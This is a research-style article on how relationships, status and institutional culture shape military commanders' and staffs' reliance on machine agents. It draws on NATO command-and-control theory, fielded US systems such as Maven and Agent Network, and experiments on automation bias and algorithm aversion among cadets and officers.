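# How relationships, status and institutional culture shape military command with machine agents

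## Command, staffs and the machine agents now working in them

Armed forces now use software in their headquarters to search intelligence, draft plans and propose targets. In a few places, such software may soon act on a network by itself. A machine agent here means software or a robot that makes recommendations or acts with some autonomy within a human organisation. Research on military command with machine agents examines when commanders and their staffs accept, question or set aside what these agents produce. Their response depends partly on the agent's accuracy, but also on whether a trusted colleague vouches for it, whether it makes an experienced officer look dispensable, what the service rewards, and who is blamed when a decision goes wrong. Most of the public record on fielded systems comes from the United States, and most of the command theory in this section comes from NATO research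 groups.

### Command, control and the staff

Command is the authority to set a purpose, assign tasks and make decisions, together with the duty to answer for the result. Control is monitoring and adjusting activity to keep it in line with the commander's decisions. Soldiers shorten the two to "C2", which obscures a difference that starts to matter when software is introduced. A program can do much of the work of control, such as tracking fuel, flagging a unit that has fallen behind or redrawing a route, but it can't take on the duty to answer for the result because it can't be court-martialed.

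The phrase "command and control" is much newer than the practice. NATO's *C2 Agility*, the 2013 final report of a research group labelled SAS-085, finds what looks like its first modern use in Jomini's *The Art of War* of 1838. Before that, people spoke of a commander, who from the time of the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus (1594–1632) also had a staff to help him. By the late eighteenth century, weapons had gained so much range and accuracy that armies had to spread out. One person could no longer direct everything, so forces that could delegate had the advantage. But delegation works only if the people far from the commander understand the situation roughly as he does, and before computers that understanding came from doctrine, long training and experienced professionals. Prussian officers disagreed about how much to delegate. Some led "by task", an ancestor of what armies now call mission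 command, in which a commander states the purpose and leaves subordinates free to choose how to achieve it. Others resisted and kept leading by orders.

A commander who delegates hands over a decision right, which is the right to make a certain decision without asking permission. A battalion commander, for example, may hold the right to move companies around but not to cross a river. The term applies to machines as easily as to people.

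The staff are the people in a headquarters who gather information, prepare options and pass on orders. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, they exist because no commander can absorb all the intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply limits while constantly having to make decisions. Armies therefore divide the work among sections for intelligence, operations, logistics and so on. Each section keeps a "running estimate", a continuously updated judgement of what the information in its area means for the plan.

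A finding passes through several people before it reaches the commander. An intelligence analyst looks at last night's imagery and concludes that an enemy brigade has moved its fuel forward. Her section head decides whether that conclusion is solid enough to change the section's estimate. If it is, planners work it into the courses of action, which are the candidate plans for the commander. Logistics officers check whether there are enough trucks for each plan. A chief of staff settles disagreements and decides what goes into the briefing. The commander hears two or three options and a recommendation, asks questions, and chooses. At every handover someone can drop the finding, soften it or sharpen it, usually for reasons that involve other people as well as the enemy. Commanders also routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs show them raw data when they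 want a conclusion, according to a US Army finding reported by War on the Rocks.

### What makes a force networked

NATO task group SAS-085 complained that many people think of a networked force only as radios and data links. Those links make a different way of commanding feasible, in which units share more information and collaborate more directly, so that dispersed people see the situation alike and can coordinate without waiting for instructions. NATO's *Executive Overview Task Group SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* describes any approach to command by three dimensions, which it takes from an earlier group, SAS-050. A US Department of Defense working group had introduced them in 2004.

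| Dimension | Rigid hierarchy | "Edge" organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation of decision rights: who may decide what without asking | The commander decides, others ask | Units decide for themselves within a shared purpose |
| Patterns of interaction: who deals with whom | Up and down the chain | Anyone with anyone |
| Distribution of information: who sees what | Each level sees what it needs for its task | Nearly everyone sees nearly everything |

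Together the three form a box, with the hierarchy near one corner and the edge organisation near the opposite one. For example, a drone crew in one battalion sees the enemy bringing bridging equipment up to a river, but the guns that could hit it belong to the neighbouring battalion. In the hierarchy, the crew reports to its company, the company to the battalion and the battalion to the brigade, whose commander decides and sends an order down through the neighbouring battalion to the guns. The gunners first learn of the bridge from the order to destroy it. In the edge organisation, the crew posts the sighting on a picture that everyone shares. The gun battery sees it, calls the crew to confirm, judges that a strike fits the brigade's purpose, and fires on authority it already holds.

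The edge version is faster, but it may be wrong, because the brigade commander may want the enemy to cross there for reasons that only three people know. SAS-085 concluded from its case studies and simulation experiments that no "one-size-fits-all" approach exists. More networked approaches suited the harder and faster-changing missions, while less networked ones suited some others. The ability to recognise that circumstances had changed and to switch approaches helped most.

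For coalitions and other collections of separate organisations, NATO researchers use a version of the same box to show how much authority the members hand to the group, and they mark five positions in it. "Conflicted" partners share nothing and risk getting in each other's way. "De-conflicted" partners tell each other where their areas meet and what limits apply there. "Coordinated" and "collaborative" partners share progressively more of their plans and activities, and "edge" is the far corner again. An earlier group, SAS-065, had placed all five along the diagonal of the box because it believed a force that moves along one dimension ought to move along the others too. SAS-085 was less sure and thought positions off the diagonal had merit in some circumstances. It also warned that organisations which restrict contact and information without regard to who holds the decision rights can expect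 dysfunctional behaviour.

That disagreement matters for headquarters with machine agents. A software platform that gives many thousands of users the same picture moves a force far along the information dimension, but it need not change who holds decision rights. A captain may then see as much as a general while having no more authority than before, which is an awkward, off-diagonal position. The technology also does not determine where a force ends up. When SAS-065 examined operations in which the partners had failed to adopt a suitable approach, it traced the failures to missing trust and cultural differences as well as to equipment that could not exchange data.

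### Recommending and acting

In 2018 another NATO group, SAS-143, asked what happens to this scheme when some of the entities in it are artificial. Its slides, *Agile Multi-Domain C2* (2018), define a "non-human intelligent collaborator" as an artificial entity that can engage with its environment autonomously, in direct interaction or interdependence with humans and other artificial entities, to meet an objective. Under this definition, the human and the machine are supposed to complement each other's decisions and actions. To do so, they must be able to understand complex ideas (as far as the activity demands), adapt to the environment, and combine skill at the task with "social and team related skills". The slides call an organisation, or a group of organisations, socio-technical if it grants "significant decision rights and autonomy" to such collaborators or to autonomous systems. These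 definitions date from 2018, and C2COE, NATO's centre of excellence for command and control, has since announced the group's final report.

Other writers use "socio-technical" more loosely. The International C2 Institute's *Call for Papers* (2024) applies it to any system with human and technological components, which would include any headquarters that uses telephones. The narrower definition is more useful here because it depends only on whether the machine holds decision rights. The *Call for Papers* describes machines changing from support tools into "team members and commanders", and it lists the allocation of decision rights in mixed teams, with the accountability that follows, among the most significant open challenges.

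Formally, a decision-support system only recommends, and a person accepts or rejects each recommendation. An agent that acts can do something, such as cut off a suspicious network connection, before anyone has approved that particular act. People have still exercised judgement, but earlier and in general terms, when they wrote the limits within which the agent may operate. At least one person has the chance to stop a wrong recommendation in the case at hand, whereas the last human decision before a wrong action may have been made weeks earlier by someone who never saw the case.

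The line between recommending and deciding is not always clear. A recommender that scans ten thousand reports and displays five has determined what the staff will not read, though few organisations would list that as a decision right. Speed also changes the staff's work. War on the Rocks describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which software produced courses of action in under a minute, with a viability rating of 97 per cent, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48 per cent. The comparison favours the software because the vendor had cleaned and translated the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that still needed experienced planners. Even so, people who receive a finished plan in a minute have a different job from those who spend twenty minutes building one, because they have to find the flaws in reasoning they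 did not do themselves.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Official names changed during the year, which makes the sources confusing. The Trump administration rebranded the US Department of Defense as the Department of War, and in September 2026 the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programmes continue unchanged.

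The largest of the systems involved in operations is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Google was a partner in the project until employee protests led it to withdraw in 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, which draws partly on Palantir's own demonstrations, reports that the current platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and other data from more than 150 sources. Image-recognition software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes an aircraft or launcher and a munition for each target. The head of the US agency for geospatial intelligence said in March 2026 that Maven could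 generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

In all of this, the software makes recommendations. Palantir says people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said on 22 September 2026 that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth followed Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, said at the same event that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is about 340 a day. His figure doesn't show how many of those targets the software proposed first, or how long anyone looked at each.

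Maven is also becoming an established institution. In March 2026 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that it become a "program of record", with a stable budget line, by the end of September. NATO had acquired a version a year before. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon now also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting. On 25 November, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the Coast Guard, like other services, is pursuing it.

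Units have started to build their own smaller tools inside Maven. During Epic Fury, data scientists sat with uniformed staff on the operations floor of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo. They had orders to turn each problem an operator brought them into a working prototype within 24 hours, and they built about 33 in two weeks. One summarised the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander in 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four to five people for hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026) attributes these numbers to one official in one interview, published on 4 November. The same official said about half of the tools were still in use.

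GenAI.mil, by contrast, is a general hub through which the department's personnel use commercial language models. The Pentagon introduced it in December 2025. By late September 2026 it had drawn more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), and about half a million of its users counted as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents* (Williams, May 2026) reported that staff had also created over 100,000 agents of their own with simple building tools, for routine office work on unclassified networks. Other agents are more specialised. Working in a tent at Fort Campbell with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division, a Pentagon team built one that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to its leader, quoted on 6 November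 in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The team then enlisted the cyber officers who had helped, so that they would spread the tool to other units. Its leader evidently did not expect the time saved to persuade people by itself.

Agent Network is closer to the commander's decision. The Department of War announced it on 25 June 2026 as one of seven projects in the AI strategy set out that January in *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. "Agents" here are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, such as running a search on a schedule (Defense One, 2026). Agent Network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, states that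 the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". Three regional commands, for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, are partners in it. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents are to recommend courses of action, and that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting. These tasks cover the middle of the chain from analyst to commander, which includes the estimate, the options and some of the choice of what to show the commander.

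Cyber units have gone furthest towards using agents that act. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to train agents for jobs such as data engineer and exploitation analyst, and by 12 October it had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of them. MeriTalk (2026) reported that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that day that humans still check all of the agents' work and that his headquarters decides each week what the agents may do alone. The agents began in a closed test environment and have since worked on the Army's part of the military network. A planned system, Project Griffin, is meant to respond to intruders by itself within limits that human operators set, and the Army expected to award the first two contracts on 16 October. In The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, Eubank presents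 the remaining obstacle as human rather than technical: "Are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?"

Almost every number in this account comes from an official with a programme to defend or a company with a product to sell. User counts show that people have opened a system, but not whether they relied on it, checked it or worked around it. Outsiders have little other evidence. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in late November experts were asking the renamed AI office to publish as much as its predecessor had.

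An invented case illustrates what the counts do not measure. A division is to cross a river in two days. Its commander has favoured the northern site since the first briefing and has told her own superior so, and the operations section has built the whole plan around it. At 03:40 an agent that scans the intelligence feeds revises its assessment. Enemy artillery has probably moved within range of the northern site, and the southern one now ranks higher. So far only the captain on the night shift has seen this, and he does not have time to retrace the agent's reasoning. Last week it was right about a convoy and wrong about a minefield. His major thinks little of the agent, and the colonel who runs operations presented the northern plan in person. The captain can wake the major, add a line to the morning estimate, spend an hour looking for the reports behind the change, or leave it in the log,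 where nobody is likely to read it before the crossing. He risks being remembered for a false alarm if he wakes people and the agent is wrong, but if he says nothing and it is right, the log will show that he opened the assessment and when.

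## Accepting, questioning and overriding a machine's advice

The captain on the night shift can accept the agent's revised assessment by acting on it or passing it up as a finding. He can question it by holding it back while he looks for the reports behind it or asks someone who knows the river. Or he can override it and leave the northern site at the top of the estimate. Leaving the assessment in the log until after the crossing also overrides it, even if he doesn't see it that way. An observer could record any of these responses without asking how he feels about the agent. Reliance means acting on a machine's output, and people's feelings about the machine can be a poor guide to whether they will.

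An officer can accept a machine's advice without being influenced by it. If he has already worked out that the artillery has moved, he will accept an agent's assessment that it has. A log of accepted recommendations records only his final answer. To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided alone, so many experiments record one answer before the advice and another after it.

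### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Classifying the outcomes also requires knowing whether the advice was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) names the four combinations roughly as follows.

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| The advice is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

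Automation bias can also cause errors when the machine gives no advice, a case the table does not cover. People make an error of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alert. For example, if a recommender leaves out the only report that mentions a minefield, a crossing can go wrong even though nobody in the headquarters accepted or overrode any advice.

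An acceptance rate alone doesn't show how well a staff separates good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose an agent makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right. One staff accepts all 100 without checking and so follows 10 wrong ones. A second accepts the 90 right ones and rejects the 10 wrong ones. A third also accepts 90, but the 10 it rejects are right, so it makes 20 mistakes by following 10 wrong recommendations and rejecting 10 right ones. The second and third staffs have the same acceptance rate, though one is the best of the three and the other the worst. The staff that checked nothing makes half as many mistakes as the worst one. If an official announces that commanders accept nine in ten of a system's targets, that figure alone is therefore no reason to be pleased or alarmed. The same is true of a high override rate, which some people would take as proof of vigilance.

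A single bad outcome doesn't establish a bias either. If a system is right 95 times in 100, and an analyst who can't check it is right 70 times in 100 by herself, her best policy is to accept all its advice. Five times in 100 she will accept wrong advice and be classed as showing automation bias, though she has done nothing unreasonable. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, avoid this problem by defining both failings against the evidence. They define automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion as rejecting an algorithm for one's own judgement despite evidence in the algorithm's favour.

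Both depart from calibrated reliance, which means relying on a machine as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. A good average doesn't establish that accuracy. The captain's agent was right about a convoy and wrong about a minefield, so he needs to know whether its advice on artillery is likely to be as accurate as its advice on the convoy. Good performance can also make calibration harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked two hundred recommendations and found no errors has little reason to check the next one carefully.

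### Following wrong advice

Researchers have rarely measured how soldiers respond to a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all taking a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the experiment. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey in nine countries.

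Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wing tip and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds, five easier and five harder, with either 10 or 7 seconds to look. After answering, they saw a recommendation in most rounds from a supposed team member. The experimenters described this adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the conditions or still being tested. Participants could then keep or change their first answer. In the control rounds, the team could not be reached and the first answer stood.

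The researchers also randomised whether the advice was right, so it was right in about half the rounds, regardless of who gave it or how well tested that adviser was said to be. Participants who could identify aircraft better than chance would have done best to always ignore the advice, though no participant knew this.

Kahn and colleagues counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, and only when the advice came from the AI. The cadets abandoned their own answer for a wrong recommendation 20 times in 516 rounds, or 3.9 per cent. The civilians did so 143 times in 1,592, or 9.0 per cent. A regression that adjusts for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex gives 8.3 per cent for the cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the civilians (15.0 to 21.3).

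The adjusted rates are about twice the raw ones almost entirely because they use a different denominator, rather than because of the adjustment itself. The raw percentages divide the errors by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could commit the error. The regression includes only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. If half of the easier AI rounds had wrong advice, as the design implies, the raw rates become 20 in about 258 (7.8 per cent) for the cadets and 143 in about 796 (18.0 per cent) for the civilians, close to the adjusted figures. These rates are more useful to a commander, who wants to know how often people follow a machine when it is wrong. By either measure, the cadets erred less than half as often as the civilians.

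Why they did so is less clear, because the explanation may be skill at the task rather than anything to do with AI. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 per cent, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, while people who can identify the aircraft have a reason to keep their own answer. The gap between the groups remains when the regression includes the practice score, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. Skill also has an opposite effect. Only participants whose first answer is right can switch to a wrong one, so the cadets had proportionally more chances to be misled by the machine's advice.

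The groups also answered three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because telling one wing shape from another does not depend on the state of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They accept that exposure to new AI tools since 2022 explains some of the cadets' higher scores on AI background. They give less attention to nationality, although the cadets all attended one American academy and the civilians lived in nine countries, including China and Russia. The regression adjusts for neither country nor year. West Point also selects its cadets before it trains them. The paper's suggestion that military education produced the cadets' better calibration is plausible, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it.

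An earlier result gave some reason to expect that knowledge of AI would help. In a 2024 paper in *International Studies Quarterly*, Horowitz and Kahn analysed the whole 2022 survey of 9,000 adults. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate what they know.

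The upper end of that curve calls for some caution, because high scorers had mostly used AI and heard a lot about it but did not necessarily understand it. The background index gave two-fifths of its weight to experience with AI, two-fifths to familiarity and only one-fifth to factual knowledge, and just 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The cadets scored higher, averaging 0.41 on a reweighted index against 0.25 for the civilians, and 33 of the 236 answered both questions correctly. Yet AI background had no significant effect in the regression on wrong advice. A straight-line term can miss a curve, so this does not refute the earlier finding, but the link between the cadets' knowledge and their fewer errors remains unproven.

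Their opinions don't explain it either. Attitudes to AI had no significant effect in the regression, even though the cadets seemed wary in a way that would protect someone from bad advice. More cadets than civilians saw benefits in AI, but more of them also worried about its dangers. Cadets who disagreed that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who agreed by about 7 percentage points, while among the civilians those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by nearly 27.

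It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to machines. Over all rounds, civilians changed their answers 12.1 per cent of the time after AI advice and 11.1 per cent after human advice, while cadets did so 6.5 and 6.1 per cent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates, 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets, but the ratio between the groups is similar. The published error counts cover only the AI adviser. If wrong advice from the human analyst misled people just as often, the experiment measured deference to advice in general, and "automation bias" is too narrow a term for it.

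The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when its testing was described as still under way (4.6 per cent), whether the adviser was a person or a program. The civilians' rates were almost equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. A calibrated user should give more weight to an adviser with a better test record, but doing so did not help the cadets in this experiment because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

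### Rejecting right advice

Governments have worried more about automation bias than about its opposite. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for states to train their personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. Refusing good advice can be just as deadly. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified correctly.

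In the West Point experiment, Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 per cent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups were far more likely to discount correct advice than to follow wrong advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their aversion to algorithms.

The counts behind those percentages are hard to reconcile with that reading. The cadets' figure is 229 of 516 rounds and the civilians' is 718 of 1,592, and the totals again match all the easier rounds with AI advice. If the advice was right in half of these rounds, the cadets "rejected" correct advice in 229 of about 258 rounds and the civilians in 718 of about 796, or about nine times in ten for both groups. But the paper defines following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who answers "enemy" and then gets the same answer from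 the algorithm does not count as following it. Since the cadets had identified three-quarters of the practice aircraft correctly, they probably agreed with the correct advice from the start in most of those rounds.

Most likely, the aversion column includes people who agreed with the machine. Kahn and colleagues describe counting only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but that should have left totals much smaller than 516 and 1,592. They also acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer. Counting agreement as aversion is a different problem, because these participants received correct advice and finished with the correct answer. If the cadets did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, about 60 of the 258 rounds began with a wrong answer, and about 29 of those ended with a switch to the right one. That leaves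 about 30 true refusals instead of 229. Time pressure would change this estimate, and only the round-by-round data could give the actual figure. Until someone publishes a recount, the experiment supports a conclusion about automation bias but provides very little evidence about aversion.

An Australian simulation gives clearer evidence of people disregarding correct information, and it recorded what they did with a weapon's controls. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played the gunner of a remote weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission, and watched 12 film clips of about 20 seconds each. In some clips a stranger carrying a rifle or a camera came out of a cabin and approached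 a colleague, while in others the stranger walked past with a gun or a phone. The trainee moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or let the clip run out. The rules allowed trainees to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent, and the researchers counted a decision as correct if it obeyed those rules and the laws of war.

Some clips had accurate labels, some had false ones, and some had none. The labels were like those that object-recognition software draws around people and things. Neither the accurate nor the false labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' performance.

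The trainees could have used help with the cabin clips. They were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. If the statistical model is an ordinary logit, as is usual in this kind of work, the estimates for the sharper footage imply that they decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when he held a rifle and about 29 per cent when he held a camera, which means they shot most of the people with cameras. Dobos and colleagues suggest that participants trusted their own eyes enough to disregard the labels. On these figures, that trust was often misplaced.

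A simpler explanation is that the researchers had told the trainees in advance that labels could be wrong, and ignoring a source of unknown reliability is a defensible policy. The experiment was also small, with fewer than a thousand decisions spread over two scenes and two levels of picture quality, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves. A commander reading a ranked list of crossing sites cannot check it against her own view of the enemy's guns, so the finding may not carry over to most headquarters work.

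### Source, stakes and explanation

People appear to hold a machine to a stricter standard when they imagine deciding on a strike than when they identify aircraft silhouettes, a task in which mistakes kill nobody even in the imagined scenario. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross recreated the interface and functions of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* on 2 July.

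*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) summarises a study in which participants approved strikes more willingly when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. The gap disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no automation bias, although legal scholars commonly assume it, partly because of press reports about Israeli targeting systems in Gaza. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study.

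The direction of the gap is clear, but neither the abstract reproduced in Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, nor Shereshevsky's essay gives its size. "Aversion" also has a looser sense here than in the two-by-two, meaning that participants preferred a human source. A participant who turns down the machine's target may be right to do so, particularly with many civilians nearby. Comparing the two sources also can't show whether participants approved too many strikes from both. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the project as an experimental survey, so participants approved strikes only in a hypothetical scenario.

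The effect of added information is the most useful part of the study for anyone designing a headquarters, but it can be interpreted in two ways. More detail may help people judge each target on its merits, in which case they should approve more good targets and reject more bad ones. Or it may simply make the machine look competent, in which case they would approve more of both. The abstract favours the first interpretation, claiming that explanation "promotes more thoughtful evaluations". But Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as a reason for caution. According to the review, some explanations, both simplistic ones and those that are hard to follow, can make people who know little about AI more likely to trust it when they shouldn't. Getting people to verify the output independently worked best in the literature it covers. An experimenter could test which interpretation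 is right by deliberately including bad targets and reporting approvals of good and bad ones separately.

When recommendations came without reasons, the participants gave an intelligence officer some credit that they withheld from the system. The officer's advantage disappeared when both gave their reasons. Perhaps people assume an officer has reasons even when he doesn't give them, but give a machine the same credit only when it shows its reasons.

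A smaller study found no preference for the human adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports on 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation with an assistant that gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, each cadet answered a written dilemma about a war, choosing among five options that ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians to the reverse. The assistant then recommended minimising total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, and the cadet answered again. Finally, the assistant recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and the cadet answered a third time.

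Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer after the first recommendation, almost half of each group (20 of the 41 advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a person). Of those thirty, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. Everyone who changed their answer at that stage moved towards sparing civilians, and about a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they started.

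The cadets' written reasons fit poorly with this behaviour. Several of those with a robot objected to taking moral guidance from it, and one wrote "I do not trust the morals of a computer." One cadet called the human assistant an idiot, but nobody questioned whether he was capable of moral reasoning. Yet as a group, the cadets with a robot moved about as far as those with a human assistant. If the researchers had asked only about trust, they would have expected a difference in influence that the answers did not show. Another cadet could not remember the human assistant after working with him for three months, so for some participants the long collaboration had not built much of a relationship.

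Although the study took place in the field, the researchers measured changes in cadets' questionnaire answers, not whether cadets followed advice during the simulation. No group answered three times without advice, and no group heard the recommendations in the opposite order, so some of the swing back may have been cadets returning to their original views. The human-advised group of 21 was also too small to rule out a moderate difference between robot and human advisers. The dilemma has no right answer, so nobody can place a cadet's change of mind in the two-by-two table.

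The Israeli and American results need not conflict. The American study might have missed the gap because its sample was less than one-thirtieth the size of the Israeli one. Or familiarity might have closed the gap, since the American cadets had worked with their assistant for months, while the system was new to the Israeli participants. The tasks also differed, in that the Israeli participants had to approve a specific strike recommended by the system, while the cadets weighed numbers of deaths on the assistant's advice.

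### What the participants did not have to face

None of these experiments gave people a real opportunity to question the machine. The West Point cadets could keep an answer or change it, and the Australian trainees could shoot or wait. They couldn't ask the adviser to explain its advice, send for another picture or hand the problem to someone senior. Staff in a headquarters ordinarily do these things when they doubt a report, and each takes up someone else's time and patience. As Kahn and colleagues point out, the West Point design also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice. For a staff that lets software choose what it reads, a machine's failure to raise an alert matters at least as much as bad advice.

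Only the cadets who worked with a robot for three months had time to form habits, and that study used a questionnaire afterwards to test the effect of advice. The West Point cadets had ten rounds with an adviser that was wrong half the time, and no military would keep such a system. The danger that Lyell and Coiera describe comes from an aid that is nearly always right, and reproducing it would take weeks of uneventful use. Low error rates among cadets on their first afternoon with a system are therefore weak evidence of how the same people would perform after six months of accepting its output without mishap.

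Apart from the Israeli study, the experiments on military participants used military academy students, who decided alone. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, members of other services, and officers in mid-career or later. They also propose laboratory experiments with whole teams, in part because an organisation can cause over-reliance without any individual being biased. If standing procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, people who follow the procedures will accept wrong advice, and testing their personal judgement will not reveal the problem.

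The participants also had little to lose. The West Point cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. No commander had already declared the aircraft hostile, no colleague had built a plan on the answer, and a cadet who mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy went on to the next picture. Such pressures could make people more or less likely to accept a machine's advice. Accepting an assessment is safer for an officer when a log records who opened it and when, but riskier when a colonel has presented the opposite conclusion in person. Even if the captain believes the agent is right about the artillery, he still has to decide whether to wake a major who thinks little of the agent, and none of these experiments put anyone in that position.

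## How trust among people shapes trust in the machine

Much of what people believe about a machine comes from other people. A major may think little of an agent without having checked any of its assessments, perhaps because a friend in another division called it useless or because the major dislikes the officer who introduced it.

Trust in a person means expecting her to be competent and to mean well, and taking some risk by depending on her. Trust in a machine is an expectation about how it will perform, since it makes little sense to ask whether a route planner means well. Vouched trust is trust in a machine that arises because a trusted person recommends, built or uses it. An officer with vouched trust may know nothing about the machine's record. If the colleague who recommended it turns out to be careless, the officer has reason to doubt the machine too, even though it has not changed.

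### Definitions, and a parachute

In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Balis and O'Neill (2022) start from the usual definition of trust between people, which involves competence, goodwill and some possibility of betrayal. For machines, they drop goodwill and treat positive expectations of a system's behaviour as enough. They then list five "trust points" where a headquarters needs an appropriate level of trust: its purpose in using AI, the data, the processing, the outputs and the surrounding organisation. They write that the levels multiply, so zero trust at one point means zero trust overall.

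The multiplication in Balis and O'Neill's scheme is an assumption. Taken literally, it would give a staff with 90 per cent trust at each of the five points only 59 per cent overall. They offer no scale for any of the points and measured nothing, working from published literature and from interviews held between September 2021 and February 2022. Their scheme is a set of definitions that can serve as a checklist.

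They offer something closer to evidence when they discuss vouching, which they call "transitive trust". They report that confidence in British defence's decision-support systems is high, partly because the algorithms are simple and partly because the few users either helped to develop them or know the people who did. They also recount a retired French colonel's story about a machine without AI. When the French Army began packing parachutes by machine, the parachute regiments lost confidence. The army helped restore it by requiring the machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed.

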